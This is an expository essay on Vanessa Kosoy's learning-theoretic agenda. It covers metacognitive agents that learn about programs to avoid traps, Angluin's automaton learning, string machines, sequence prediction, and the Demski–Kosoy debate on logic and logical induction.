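| Policy | Reward if $q$ outputs 1 | Reward if $q$ outputs 0 | Expected reward |
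|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left door at once | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Take the right door at once | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Run $q$, then choose | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Running $q$ first is worth the delay if it takes fewer than 30 rounds. The agent may also doubt that $q$ will finish within its time limit. Suppose the agent stops $q$ after two rounds if there is no output, and that the lack of output leaves its 70% credence unchanged. If $r$ is the probability that $q$ finishes, the expected reward is $98\,(0.7+0.3\,r)$. This exceeds 70 if $r$ is at least about 5%, so running $q$ can be worthwhile even when it probably won't finish.

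In the original problem, the two regrets added up to at least the number of rounds under any policy. With the computer, the agent loses only two units of reward in either world. The proof no longer applies because it assumed the agent could learn nothing about the doors before taking one.

### The argument that the agent approaches the best plan

A quoted prior lets the agent treat planning as a question about computation. Since the prior is a program, another program can search for the plan with the highest expected reward under it. In the corridor, this program would check every list of turns against every hypothesis. The agent can run the program before setting off, or learn about its output in some other way.

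*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues from this that the agent will eventually act well despite traps. Running a program is usually harmless, so if the agent survives long enough, it can learn most facts about computations and then use them to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour in the outside world. Kosoy gives the argument in a few sentences, without a theorem or a rate of convergence, and each of its premises could fail.

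One premise is that running programs causes no lasting damage. A wrong guess about a program's output wastes only a little time, so the agent can learn about programs by trial and error. It can't learn about doors this way, because one wrong guess would lose it everything. Kosoy calls the premise an approximation, since a program might, for instance, exploit a fault in the hardware.

The agent must also learn the relevant facts in time. Suppose the corridor has 20 junctions and there are 80 hypotheses. Comparing one list with all the hypotheses takes 240 steps, and there are about a million lists. A computer that performs a million steps per second finds the best one in about four minutes. With 40 junctions and still 80 hypotheses, it needs more than eight years. The agent may find a faster method that works for its particular corridor, but NP-hardness limits its computer as much as any other.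 Under AIXI's prior, the exact best plan is uncomputable, so the agent could only approach it. Even learning most of the facts may not be enough if a fact it misses determines which door is fatal.

Finally, the agent has to survive until it has learned enough, and it may not have time to wait for a long computation. If both doors lock after a minute with the agent outside, a program that takes an hour is useless. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of falling into a trap in each round until it has learned enough. Its chance of surviving that long is 37% if it needs 1,000 rounds, and about 1 in 22,000 if it needs 10,000.

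Kosoy has considered assuming that the world is one where an agent can learn about traps before reaching them. A simple policy would then rarely fall into traps, and would learn enough to make a more ambitious policy safe, which would do the same for the next. She found this assumption hard to formalise. Whether the agent can learn about a trap in time depends on its whole prior and not just on the world, so she might only be assuming that the agent can learn.

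### Improving the learning algorithm

The agent can also hold quoted priors about computations, which are hypotheses that a certain program $r$ assigns good probabilities to the outputs of other programs. Kosoy concludes from this that the agent can "arguably" use what it has learned to improve its own learning algorithm.

For example, the agent's built-in beliefs might assign a probability of one half to each possible output of every program in a large family of yes-or-no programs. The program $r$ examines each program's code and gives the actual output a probability of 0.8. The agent starts with a weight of 1/1000 on the hypothesis that $r$ predicts well. Each program the agent runs multiplies the odds in favour of this hypothesis by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so after twenty programs the agent is 92% confident in it. From then on, the agent mostly predicts outputs as $r$ does, including those of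 programs it has no time to run.

The agent's update rule has not changed, and its designer never had to know about $r$. But $r$ may itself be a better learning algorithm than the one the agent started with. If so, the agent in effect adopts $r$, and may later find an even better algorithm in the same way.

Faster learning also helps the agent survive. If $r$ reduces the learning time from 1,000 rounds to 100, the agent's probability of avoiding the traps while it learns rises from 37% to 90%. However, the agent has to find $r$ first, and running $r$ takes computing time. Kosoy doesn't show that the improvement outweighs these drawbacks.

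### Traps that no computation reveals

The computer helped the agent choose between the two doors because a program's output determined which room was good. If a coin toss decided this before the agent arrived, no program the agent can run will reveal how the coin landed. A quoted prior can represent this situation, since the sampler can also toss coins, but the agent can learn by computing only that each door is fatal with probability one half.

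Most cases will be mixed. Suppose there is a 60% probability that $q$ determined the good room and a 40% probability that a fair coin did. If the agent takes the left door immediately, it is right with probability $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.5=0.62$, and its expected reward is 62. If it runs $q$ first, it is right with probability $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$, and its expected reward is 78.4. Further computation cannot raise the probability of being right above 80%, but looking through the keyhole would.

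Computing can help the agent make better use of physical evidence it already has. For example, the agent can try to decipher a coded message about the rooms outside the doors, but only if someone has left one.

Kosoy therefore claims only that quoted priors address the difficulty of computing a Bayes-optimal policy. An agent that follows such a policy perfectly can still end up in the bad room, and may do so often if its prior matches the world poorly. This leaves open what it means to learn in a world with traps.

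One standard measure, Bayesian regret, is how much more reward the agent could expect if it were told which hypothesis was true. Suppose a fair coin decided which room is good. If the agent treats "left" and "right" as two hypotheses, it could expect 100 if told the true one and 50 otherwise, so its regret is 50. If it instead uses the single hypothesis "a fair coin decides which room is good", its predictions and best policy stay the same, but being told the true hypothesis gives it no new information, so its regret is zero. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that Bayesian regret depends on which uncertainty one assigns to the choice of hypothesis and which to chance within a hypothesis.

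Kosoy has suggested using this freedom when the agent cannot learn everything in its original hypotheses. One can look for other ways of dividing the same prior, in which the hypotheses contain only what the agent can learn. In the mixed case, the hypotheses would include the output of $q$, and the coin would be treated as chance. Someone who knew only the output of $q$ could expect 80. The agent expects 78.4, so its regret is 1.6.

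### Approximation and safe exploration

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists two other ways to deal with traps, neither of which needs a computer that the agent can program. Approximation algorithms would accept a somewhat worse plan that an efficient algorithm can find. Kosoy proposes measuring the quality of a policy $\pi$ by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]}$$

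where $U$ is the total reward, $\pi^*$ the Bayes-optimal policy and $\pi_0$ some simple policy for comparison. The ratio is 0 if $\pi$ is no better than $\pi_0$ and 1 if it is as good as the best. Kosoy would like an algorithm with a guarantee close to the best that any efficient algorithm can offer, and which also learns about as fast as an ordinary learner when there happen to be no traps.

An agent that turns at random in the corridor misses all three exits one time in eight. An efficient algorithm can find a fixed list of turns that does at least as well on average. But a theorem by Johan Håstad implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a success rate above 7/8 by any fixed margin, even when a perfect list exists. The guaranteed ratio is therefore zero when measured against the list that is easy to find. A metacognitive agent with enough time before it sets off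 could find the perfect list, at least in a short corridor.

Kosoy calls the other approach the Expanding Safety Envelope. The agent starts out knowing some safe actions at every state those actions can lead to. By exploring them, it may discover more safe actions, which may lead it to still more. The guarantee compares the agent's long-run reward with that of the best policy limited to actions it can discover to be safe in this way. Kosoy notes that people learn much of their initial knowledge of what is safe from other people, and that random actions rarely do irreversible damage on a global scale.

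Suppose waiting outside the two doors is safe and earns 0.2 per round. If the agent can see into one of the rooms through a window, it looks, learns which door is safe and takes it. If there is no window, it stays outside for good and earns 20 in 100 rounds. This satisfies the guarantee, although an agent that is 70% sure of the left door could expect to earn 70 by taking it.

An agent with a rich prior can rarely be certain that an action is safe, and Kosoy expects any guarantee of optimality to be intractable if the agent sometimes tries risky actions. She suggests requiring good performance only once the agent's beliefs come close to a prior that lets it discover safe actions step by step.

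An agent can also combine safe exploration with computation. If running programs is harmless, the agent knows from the start that running $q$ is safe. When $q$'s output determines which room is good, the agent learns from it that one of the doors is safe too, and can go through that door after two rounds.

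## How facts about programs can be learned

A metacognitive agent can use its computer to test a claim about programs, but there are far too many possible claims to test them all. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests starting with hypotheses in the form of automata, because computer scientists already know how to learn these efficiently. Dana Angluin published the classic method in 1987.

### Finite automata

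A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. It begins in a start state, and each symbol moves it to a state that depends only on its current state and the symbol. Each state has an output, such as yes or no. The automaton's output for a string is the output of the state it ends in.

An automaton can serve as a hypothesis about programs if the strings it reads are programs. For example, in an invented tiny language, every string of 0s and 1s is a program. Each program starts with the number 1 and doubles it for every 1 in the string, ignoring the 0s. It then divides the result by 7 and outputs yes if the remainder is 1, and no otherwise. The program 1011 computes 8, so it outputs yes. A program with a thousand 1s computes a number with 302 digits.

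Doubling a number three times multiplies it by 8, which doesn't change its remainder, so the program outputs yes exactly if its number of 1s is divisible by three. An automaton with three states can check this without computing any large numbers. The agent doesn't know this shortcut, but can discover it by running programs.

Since programs usually have parts nested inside each other, Kosoy has in mind tree automata, which read an expression from the inside out. For example, a tree automaton with three states can find the remainder of 7 × (5 + 8) after division by 3. It replaces the numbers with their remainders 1, 2 and 2, then reduces 2 + 2 to 1, and finally 1 × 1 to 1. Angluin's method also works for tree automata, but it is easier to follow with strings.

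### Learning from runs and counterexamples

Angluin's learner can run the unknown automaton on any string and see the output. It can also propose an automaton, and if the proposal is wrong, it receives a counterexample, a string on which the two automata give different outputs.

The learner keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the automaton's output for the beginning followed by the continuation. Two beginnings that lead to the same state must have equal rows, because the automaton treats everything that follows in the same way. Beginnings with different rows must therefore lead to different states. The learner assumes that beginnings with equal rows lead to the same state until it finds evidence against this.

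At first, the only continuation is to add nothing. The empty program outputs yes. Adding a 0 still gives yes, but adding a 1 gives no, so the learner needs a second state. It then tries adding each symbol to the program 1:

| Beginning | Output |
|---|---|
| empty | yes |
| 0 | yes |
| 1 | no |
| 10 | no |
| 11 | no |

Both extensions of 1 have the same row as 1. The learner proposes a two-state automaton that moves from yes to no at the first 1 and stays there. Under this proposal, only programs without any 1s output yes. The proposal is wrong, and the learner receives the counterexample 111.

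The learner now adds the beginnings 11 and 111 to those it extends by each symbol. The programs 1 and 11 both output no, so they seemed to lead to the same state. But adding another 1 gives no in one case and yes in the other, which proves that the states are different. The learner therefore adds a column for the continuation 1:

| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no |
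| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

There are three different rows, and 111 has the same row as the empty string, so the third 1 leads back to the start. Adding a 0 never changes the row. The learner proposes an automaton with three states, in which each 1 moves to the next state and each 0 leaves the state unchanged. This automaton is correct, and the learner used 14 runs and two proposals to find it.

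If the smallest correct automaton has $n$ states, the table can never have more than $n$ different rows. Every counterexample leads to at least one new row, so the learner makes at most $n-1$ wrong proposals. With $k$ symbols in the alphabet and counterexamples of at most $m$ symbols, the number of runs is at most

$$(k+1)\,n\,\big(n+m(n-1)\big)$$

The last factor is the maximum number of beginnings the learner extends. Each beginning gets a row, as does each of its $k$ extensions, and there are at most $n$ columns. For an automaton with 100 states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, the bound is three million runs, while there are $10^{400}$ ways to choose the next state for every state and symbol.

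Without counterexamples, there is no such bound. An automaton that outputs yes only for a single 20-bit password has 22 states, but a learner that can only run it faces the same long search as the agent at the password terminal. If the learner can also make proposals, it can propose that the output is always no, and the counterexample it receives will be the password.

### Where the counterexamples come from

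The agent can get the output for any string by running the program on its computer, but nobody corrects its proposals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two substitutes for such corrections.

If the agent knows the distribution of the programs it will have to predict, it can draw programs from that distribution, run them and compare their outputs with its proposal. Among programs of ten symbols, the two-state proposal is wrong about the 33% that have three, six or nine 1s, so a few random tests will probably show that it is wrong.

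A proposal that passes many tests may still be wrong, but probably only for a small share of programs. If the agent runs about 530 tests on the first proposal, and 70 more on each later one than on the one before, this share is at most 1% with a probability of at least 99%. Unlike the sample bound for learning by computation, these numbers do not depend on how complex the proposal is, because the agent uses its runs to construct one hypothesis at a time and then tests it, instead of selecting from all hypotheses at once.

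The other substitute is to use the current proposal to answer questions until an answer turns out to be wrong, which makes that question a counterexample. Since there can be at most $n-1$ counterexamples, the agent makes at most $n-1$ mistakes, even if an opponent picks the questions. If a manufacturer always showed the lock the same rare exception, random tests could not protect the agent, but with this method it gets the exception wrong once and then corrects its proposal. The agent must, however, find out that it was wrong, have time for further runs before the next question, and survive the mistake, which it could not do at the two doors.

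### A failed plan as a counterexample

Kosoy's larger aim is to plan well under a prior for which the best plan is too hard to compute. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she asks whether query learning could help when the agent can at least sample worlds from the prior efficiently. The agent would form a hypothesis about the relevant computations. This would give it a coarser description of the prior, simple enough for it to find the best plan. The description would imply a certain reward for that plan. If the plan earned less under the true prior, the hypothesis would be false, and the agent would look for a specific program whose output the hypothesis gets wrong. It could then correct the hypothesis and plan again.

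For example, in the corridor with three exits, suppose the sampling program turns a string of coin tosses into a list of exits, and the agent hypothesizes that at least one exit is always a left turn. Turning left at every junction should then always lead to an exit. The agent simulates this plan in many sampled worlds until, in one of them, it reaches the end of the corridor without finding an exit. The coin tosses that produced this world are a counterexample to the hypothesis.

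It is less clear how to refute a hypothesis about an average. Suppose the hypothesis states that turning left everywhere succeeds in 95% of worlds, but in a large sample it succeeds in only 87.5%. The hypothesis is almost certainly false, but it allows for some failures, so no single failure is a counterexample. Kosoy assumes that there is some way to produce a counterexample but does not specify it.

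In her later notes, she sketches a related model for dealing with traps. The agent can efficiently calculate its prior's probabilities for the next observation after any history, as is possible with a small set of hypotheses. It treats these calculations as programs and learns what she calls metahypotheses about them. A metahypothesis could be a small automaton that tracks the history, with incomplete predictions for each state. Another automaton might specify which actions are safe, meaning they never lead to a long-term loss.

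The agent learns metahypotheses in simulation, where falling into a trap does no harm. A second algorithm uses what the agent has learned to act and explore in the real world. In the simplest version, the agent finishes all its simulation before acting. In a more realistic version, it keeps simulating as it acts, always starting from the current history. The agent can then exploit a useful metahypothesis whenever one applies to its situation. Kosoy calls such guarantees opportunistic. She thinks efficient algorithms for this probably exist under suitable assumptions, but the sketch contains no proof.

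### Programs that are not automata

Many programs do not behave like any finite automaton. One example is a program that outputs yes if its input contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s. An automaton would have to keep track of how many more 0s than 1s it has read. This difference can be arbitrarily large, but the number of states is fixed. Angluin's learner would keep receiving counterexamples and adding states forever, so there would be no limit on its mistakes.

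*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls even the learning of automata infamous for its impossibility results. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given list of strings and outputs is NP-hard. The learner in this setting can't choose which strings to run. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later studied collections of automata that output yes only if every member does. They showed that if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict these outputs in general, even if it can choose its inputs.

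### String machines

Such collections matter because they can be much smaller than a single automaton that does the same job. A single automaton needs 15,015 states to check whether the number of 1s is divisible by 15,015. But 15,015 is 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13, so five counters with 39 states in total can do the same check. Angluin's learner would still need a row for each of the 15,015 states.

Kosoy's string machines are a language for building automata from smaller parts. It is based on string diagrams, which category theorists use to show how operations combine. Each operation is a box, and wires connect its inputs and outputs to those of other boxes. The language can also describe transducers, which are automata that write a string of symbols instead of giving a single output, and the parts can involve chance. One version can describe any Turing machine, but it has natural restrictions.

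*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes string machines as a possible basis for a prior that favours simple hypotheses, can describe complicated worlds and is still efficient to use. Developing such a prior would require knowing what different versions of the language can express and how hard it is to evaluate a diagram. Kosoy also wants a learning algorithm whose number of queries grows with the size of the diagram instead of the number of states. A learner with unlimited computing time could make few mistakes by always giving the answer that most remaining hypotheses support. But if the language can express all collections of automata, Angluin and Kharitonov's result suggests that no efficient algorithm can do as well.

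A small diagram can also take very long to evaluate. If a transducer writes every symbol twice, connecting thirty of them in a row turns a single symbol into more than a billion. Ali Cataltepe, whom Kosoy mentored in the MATS programme, developed a way to account for running time in the formalism, using a variant called filtered string machines. Kosoy considers the method elegant, but in a later comment on the agenda she still described the search for a suitable language as wide open.

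### Predicting outputs in order

Sometimes the agent has to predict outputs in an order it didn't choose. This is trivial if a deterministic automaton produces the sequence without reading any input, because the automaton eventually returns to an earlier state and the sequence repeats. Kosoy (2026) studies more varied sequences in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, including some produced by an automaton that reads the position of each symbol, written in a fixed base.

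The doubling programs produce such a sequence if we number them in binary. Programs 0 to 7 output yes, no, no, no, no, no, no, yes. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, but the three-state automaton can compute any symbol from its position.

To predict a sequence like this, Kosoy divides the history into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on symbols (for base 2), and stores each different block only once, as a pair of shorter blocks. If the automaton has $m$ states and reads the leading digits first, there are at most $m$ different blocks of each length, because the state after the leading digits determines the rest of the block. For the doubling programs, about 60 stored blocks are therefore enough for a million outputs. The algorithm compares the current, unfinished block with the stored ones and predicts the symbol that follows in most of the matches. For base $k$ and $n$ symbols,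 the number of mistakes is at most of the order of

$$k\,m\,\log(m+1)\,(\log n)^2$$

This requires knowing the right base, and there is usually no reason to prefer one base over another. Kosoy therefore also measures complexity by the size of the smallest straight-line program, which builds a sequence by joining shorter pieces, without loops. The Fibonacci word, for example, begins with the pieces 0 and 01, and each new piece is the last one followed by the one before it, which gives 010, 01001 and 01001010. Twenty-nine rules, each joining two pieces, are enough to describe its first 1,346,269 symbols.

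The algorithm for these sequences uses LZ77, a standard compression method. It divides the history into factors, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something earlier. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm finds all earlier occurrences of the current factor and picks the symbol that most often followed them.

After the eight symbols 01001010, the current factor is 10. It occurred twice before, once followed by 0 and once by 1, so the predictions are tied. The next symbol is 0, which matches only the first of these occurrences, and that occurrence correctly predicts the next two symbols, 1 and 0.

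Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake within a factor, at least half the votes were wrong, so at least half the occurrences drop out. There are fewer than $n$ of them at the start, which allows at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes, plus one on the factor's first symbol. With $m$ factors, the total is at most

$$m\,(1+\log_2 n)$$

The number of factors is never larger than the size of the smallest straight-line program. The algorithm therefore makes fewer than 1,250 mistakes on the 1,346,269 symbols of the Fibonacci word, an error rate of less than 0.1%. It works directly on the compressed history, so its memory and its time per prediction grow only polynomially with $m$ and $\log n$.

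Kosoy calls such measures candidate tractable analogues of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. An agent with limited resources would need a tractable measure of simplicity like this for its prior. Her results also show that predicting a sequence can be much easier than finding the rule behind it. She cites an NP-hardness proof by Christopher Duffy and colleagues for L-systems, which are rules that repeatedly replace each symbol of a string with other symbols. The sequence in the proof is periodic, so it is trivial to predict.

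These algorithms solve only part of the problem for metacognitive agents. They do not choose which programs to run or connect outputs to actions or rewards. The bound on mistakes is also useful only when the whole sequence is highly compressible. It does not help when only the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the rest are random, a case that incomplete hypotheses can handle.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) is about automata that read the digits of the position from right to left, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) is about a tradeoff between efficiency and expressivity.

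### Learning how to learn

An agent that can form hypotheses about programs can also form them about learning algorithms, as with the program $r$ that predicted other programs' outputs. Kosoy presented a formal version in a 2023 talk and later wrote it up in her notes. Each hypothesis about computations comes with a prior over more specific hypotheses, and this prior determines how the agent keeps learning after it accepts the broader hypothesis.

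Kosoy also constructs a metahypothesis for every program that describes a belief about computations, namely that this belief is true, whatever it turns out to be. This is circular, because the belief may concern the program's own output. A probability distribution over answer sheets determines what the program is likely to output, and the output restricts which distributions are allowed. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one distribution always satisfies the restriction it produces.

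In her definition, an agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions. First, its hypotheses must include all these metahypotheses, whose complexity may grow only slowly with that of the programs they refer to. Second, it must have a good regret bound that takes into account the prior of each hypothesis. If a program describes a better way to learn, an agent that meets both conditions must be able to discover this and use it for further learning. The definition describes what such an agent should achieve but does not provide an algorithm.

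In her notes, Kosoy also asks whether mathematics always has more structure for an agent to discover. She first considered requiring that every true hypothesis can be refined by adding at least one more true fact. This requirement is trivial to meet, because one can always add the output of another program, but memorising an output is not the same as discovering structure.

Requiring infinitely many new facts does not help either. Suppose all an agent knows about the doubling programs is that their 0s do not affect the output. If it memorises that 111 outputs yes, it also knows the outputs of 0111, 1011 and infinitely many other programs.

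Her third version requires a true refinement that the agent could not reach by adding any finite number of observations to what it already knows. The rule that the number of 1s must be divisible by three is such a refinement. An agent that knows only that 0s make no difference could run every program with up to a hundred 1s and still not know what a program with 101 1s outputs. Kosoy thinks it very probable that every true hypothesis about computations has a refinement of this kind, but she has not proved it.

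## Does the agent need logic?

An agent that learns about programs by running them never has to prove anything. Mathematicians also do calculations, but they can settle infinitely many cases with a single proof. Turing RL emerged from a 2019 discussion in which Demski argued that a theory of intelligent agents has to include something like logic. Kosoy doubted that logic would add anything.

### Demski's case for logic

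Demski began with prediction. An agent's task is to obtain reward, and predicting its observations can help, even though the predictions themselves earn no reward. In principle, the agent could learn from rewards alone, by trying out strategies and keeping those that work. But if it also makes predictions, it can learn a great deal just by watching. For example, a bird that has seen another bird at the levers already knows which lever to try first.

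Demski thought that reasoning about mathematics could help in a similar way. The agent would set itself puzzles to find out which ways of reasoning work. It could check its answers about programs it can run, then apply the methods that did well to programs it has no time to run. Some of the resulting answers would be useful in the outside world.

The doubling programs show how this might work. A program with a million 1s ends with a 301,030-digit number, and reaching it by repeated doubling means writing about 150 billion digits along the way. Suppose the agent has learned from short programs that the output is yes exactly when the number of 1s is divisible by three. It can then answer immediately that the long program outputs no.

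An agent that reasons like this might also do well in a new situation, such as its first real game of chess. Demski argued that an agent that quickly becomes good at a game like chess has probably been learning from imagined games, though he did not expect a learning agent to get everything right on the first try.

He added a condition that he had heard from Jack Gallagher. A theorist has to look at a sequence of similar decisions to judge whether an agent handles that kind of decision well, but the agent should not need to know the sequence. A designer who gives the agent a list of relevant practice problems has already done part of the reasoning. A good agent would think of playing chess against itself without anyone setting that up as training.

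Demski admitted that his argument had a gap. A strategy can contain its own predictions and reasoning, so an agent that learns only from rewards could in principle acquire both. Under standard learning theory, the only argument for logic might then be that it leads to a better prior over strategies. He considered this a weakness of the standard theory.

### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy objected to starting from what happens inside the agent. She wrote that we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but that we should be able to say what they achieve. She would first state a requirement, such as a regret bound, and then look for algorithms that meet it.

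Prediction passes this test. Regret bounds are stated only in terms of reward, but the algorithms for which Kosoy proves them use posterior sampling, which requires hypotheses that predict observations. She knew of no comparable result for logic, though she said she would be very interested in being proved wrong. She did not reject the idea of an agent that makes up mathematical puzzles, but she wanted a precise statement of the advantage the agent would gain by doing so.

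Kosoy was more sceptical about theorem-proving, which one might argue the agent needs in order to learn about programs that take too long for it to run. She did not believe that this would lead to a tractable method that could do anything a simpler method without logic could not. Searching for proofs takes a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about $10^{130}$ texts of 100 symbols, and most interesting proofs are longer.

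On chess, Kosoy replied that the agent still needs a training sequence, because otherwise it could never learn the rules. Demski agreed. He had meant only that the agent may have enough experience to learn the rules but not to play well, and that computation can make up for the missing experience. Kosoy's argument about the slow and the fast program is a more precise version of the same idea.

They also came to agree on much of the rest. Demski explained that he wanted the agent to learn from short programs how to judge long ones, rather than prove theorems about the long ones. Kosoy saw merit in this idea and thought Turing RL could implement it without formal logic. Demski accepted that Turing RL captured part of what he wanted, but he also wanted a theory of how people estimate the probability of an unproved mathematical statement, whether or not that theory improves any regret bound.

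In fact, a metacognitive agent could use proofs even if its designer had not built in any logic. A proof checker is a program, so the agent can run it. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that a certain checker accepts only true claims about the outputs of $f$, and otherwise expects an accepted claim to be right one time in ten. After running $f$ on six numbers and finding the accepted claim correct each time, it is 99.9% confident in the checker. It can then rely on a proof that two programs always agree, which no number of test runs could establish. (This is an invented example, and it leaves open how the agent finds the proofs.)

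Kosoy later made a similar conjecture, that the ability to reason deductively is the product of a learning algorithm. An agent that learned to reason this way would not be committed to one system of axioms, because it could learn from experience which systems are useful. In a later exchange, Demski wrote that he did not want to call an agent defective for failing to respect logic, and that he could not name a decision problem on which such an agent would do badly. He still thought that a theory is less revealing if it leaves out the agent's logical reasoning, since a highly capable agent would probably reason logically in some form.

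### Logical induction

Much of Demski's thinking came from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published it in 2016. *Logical induction incomplete*, a reading guide to the work, points out that ordinary logic provides no way to judge how likely such statements are, although mathematicians often have strong intuitions about them.

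The method works like a stock market. Every sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the sentence's current probability. Each day, a separate procedure outputs more theorems. The traders are programs that compute what to buy and sell at each set of prices, and their running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days.

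A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false to the sentences that does not contradict the theorems announced so far. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

This requirement means, among other things, that the price of every sentence must converge. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time without ever risking more than 40. The prices of a sentence and its negation must also add up to a dollar in the long run, because the two shares together are always worth exactly a dollar. If they kept costing only 90 cents together, a trader could make 10 cents from every pair.

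Market prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs arrive. For each doubling program whose number of 1s is a multiple of 3, the sentence stating that it outputs yes is true, but the proof for a long program may appear only after a long delay. A trader that uses this pattern can buy each sentence when it comes up, limit the amount it has invested at any time, and collect a dollar per share once the proofs appear. If these shares kept selling for 90 cents, the trader would exploit the market. So the prices at which new sentences first come up must approach a dollar.

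If no trader can efficiently find a pattern in a set of claims, the market prices them according to how often such claims are true. For instance, it would price claims that certain remote digits of π are sevens at about 10 cents each, as long as one in ten of these claims is true and no efficient trader can tell which.

Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a computable market of this kind exists. Their algorithm gives each trader a limited budget and combines the traders' orders. It then finds prices at which the traders as a group gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices exist because the traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. The permitted gain halves every day, so the total gain over all days is limited.

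The designer does not have to program the market to respect logical rules. In the seminar slides *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016) explains that a sufficiently powerful procedure for balancing bets can and must learn to imitate the deductive rules that settle those bets. This is close to Kosoy's conjecture that an agent learns deduction.

### Accurate beliefs and good decisions

Kosoy acknowledges in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that metacognitive agents are closely related to this work, and that logical induction may be useful in the theory. But she has four complaints about logical induction. The first is that its guarantee concerns only beliefs, while she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals in the outside world.

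A logical inductor can be turned into an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to the market. But traders who bet on what will happen if the agent takes a certain action get their money back if the agent does something else. If the agent never takes that action, no trader can profit from correcting a wrong price. So an agent that wrongly believes an action is bad may avoid it forever.

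Occasional random trials solve this problem but not all others. In an example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent can take 5 or 10, and receives an extra 100 if a predictor's forecast is that it will take the 5. An agent that almost always takes the 5 gets 105. When it takes the 10 as a trial, it gets 110, because the forecast was still the 5. An agent that almost always takes the 10 gets 10, and only 5 when it takes the 5 as a trial. In both cases the 10 looks better, so the agent ends up taking it and misses the extra 100, even though its beliefs about the results of its trials are correct.

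*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead uses reward to judge agents that repeatedly face decisions and cannot do all the relevant calculations. A hypothesis in this theory recommends actions and promises a certain reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those that keep their promises of high reward. At the lock, one hypothesis might always recommend pressing 4 and promise a reward of 1. It would soon fail, while a hypothesis that promises 1 and calculates $f(k)$ in time would succeed.

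Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents learn to value a lottery at its expected reward, even if the lottery depends on a calculation that only looks random to them. The complaint therefore applies to logical induction itself, but not to all the work that builds on it. Their theory does not cover traps, however, because an agent that tests every hypothesis infinitely often will eventually test one that recommends the fatal door.

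### How fast the market learns

Kosoy also objects that logical induction's guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful rates of convergence. The algorithm learns from theorems in a fixed order, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient. A metacognitive agent should instead choose which programs to run so that it needs few samples.

According to one reply in a forum discussion, the proof does contain a bound if one keeps track of the finite quantities. The bound limits the number of mistakes, as is usual in learning theory, but not the time until the last one. For example, suppose a trader knows a pattern and starts with $2^{-40}$ of all the money in a market. It invests everything whenever a sentence that fits the pattern costs 90 cents or less, and each sentence settles before the next one comes up. Its wealth grows by at least a ninth each time. After 264 such purchases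 it would own more than all the money in the market, so the market can make this mistake at most 263 times.

The calculation depends on bets being settled quickly. If the theorem for the $n$th sentence appears only on day $2^n$, the trader's first bet pays out on day 2, and the trader can then put the money on a bet that pays out on day 4. The next payouts come on day 16 and day 65,536. The fifth comes on day $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The trader could make money faster by betting on related sentences that settle sooner, but only if the fixed list of theorems happens to include them early, whereas a metacognitive agent could run some shorter programs.

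Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, whatever method sets the prices. No program can name, for every sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within 10 cents of its final value. If one could, every provable sentence would cost at least 90 cents on its named day and every refutable one at most 10. The program could then be used to separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do. Kosoy's requirement is more modest, since the agent only has to learn facts that affect its reward, at a rate that depends on their complexity.

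### Computing time and better ways to learn

The third complaint is that logical induction in its present form does not account for computational complexity. The definition does limit traders to polynomial running time, so it compares the market with what efficient reasoners could discover. But the market itself may take far longer to run than its traders. To enforce the traders' budgets, the published algorithm has to consider their losses in every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. With a hundred undecided and unrelated sentences, there are about $10^{30}$ such assignments.

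Demski conceded in 2019 that logical induction is infeasible and cannot be how people estimate the probability of mathematical statements. He valued it because it clarifies what it means to estimate these probabilities well. Others have defended it on similar grounds, arguing that practical systems may come close enough to the ideal for many of its properties to carry over. One can also run the algorithm with a limited number of traders, but its guarantee then covers only those traders.

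Kosoy has no feasible algorithm for a rich class of hypotheses either. She hopes to find a class that is richer than environments with few states, which are too simple, but narrower than all short programs with a fixed polynomial time limit, for which she says an efficient algorithm can be ruled out. She thinks the simplest explanation for the success of deep learning is that such a class exists.

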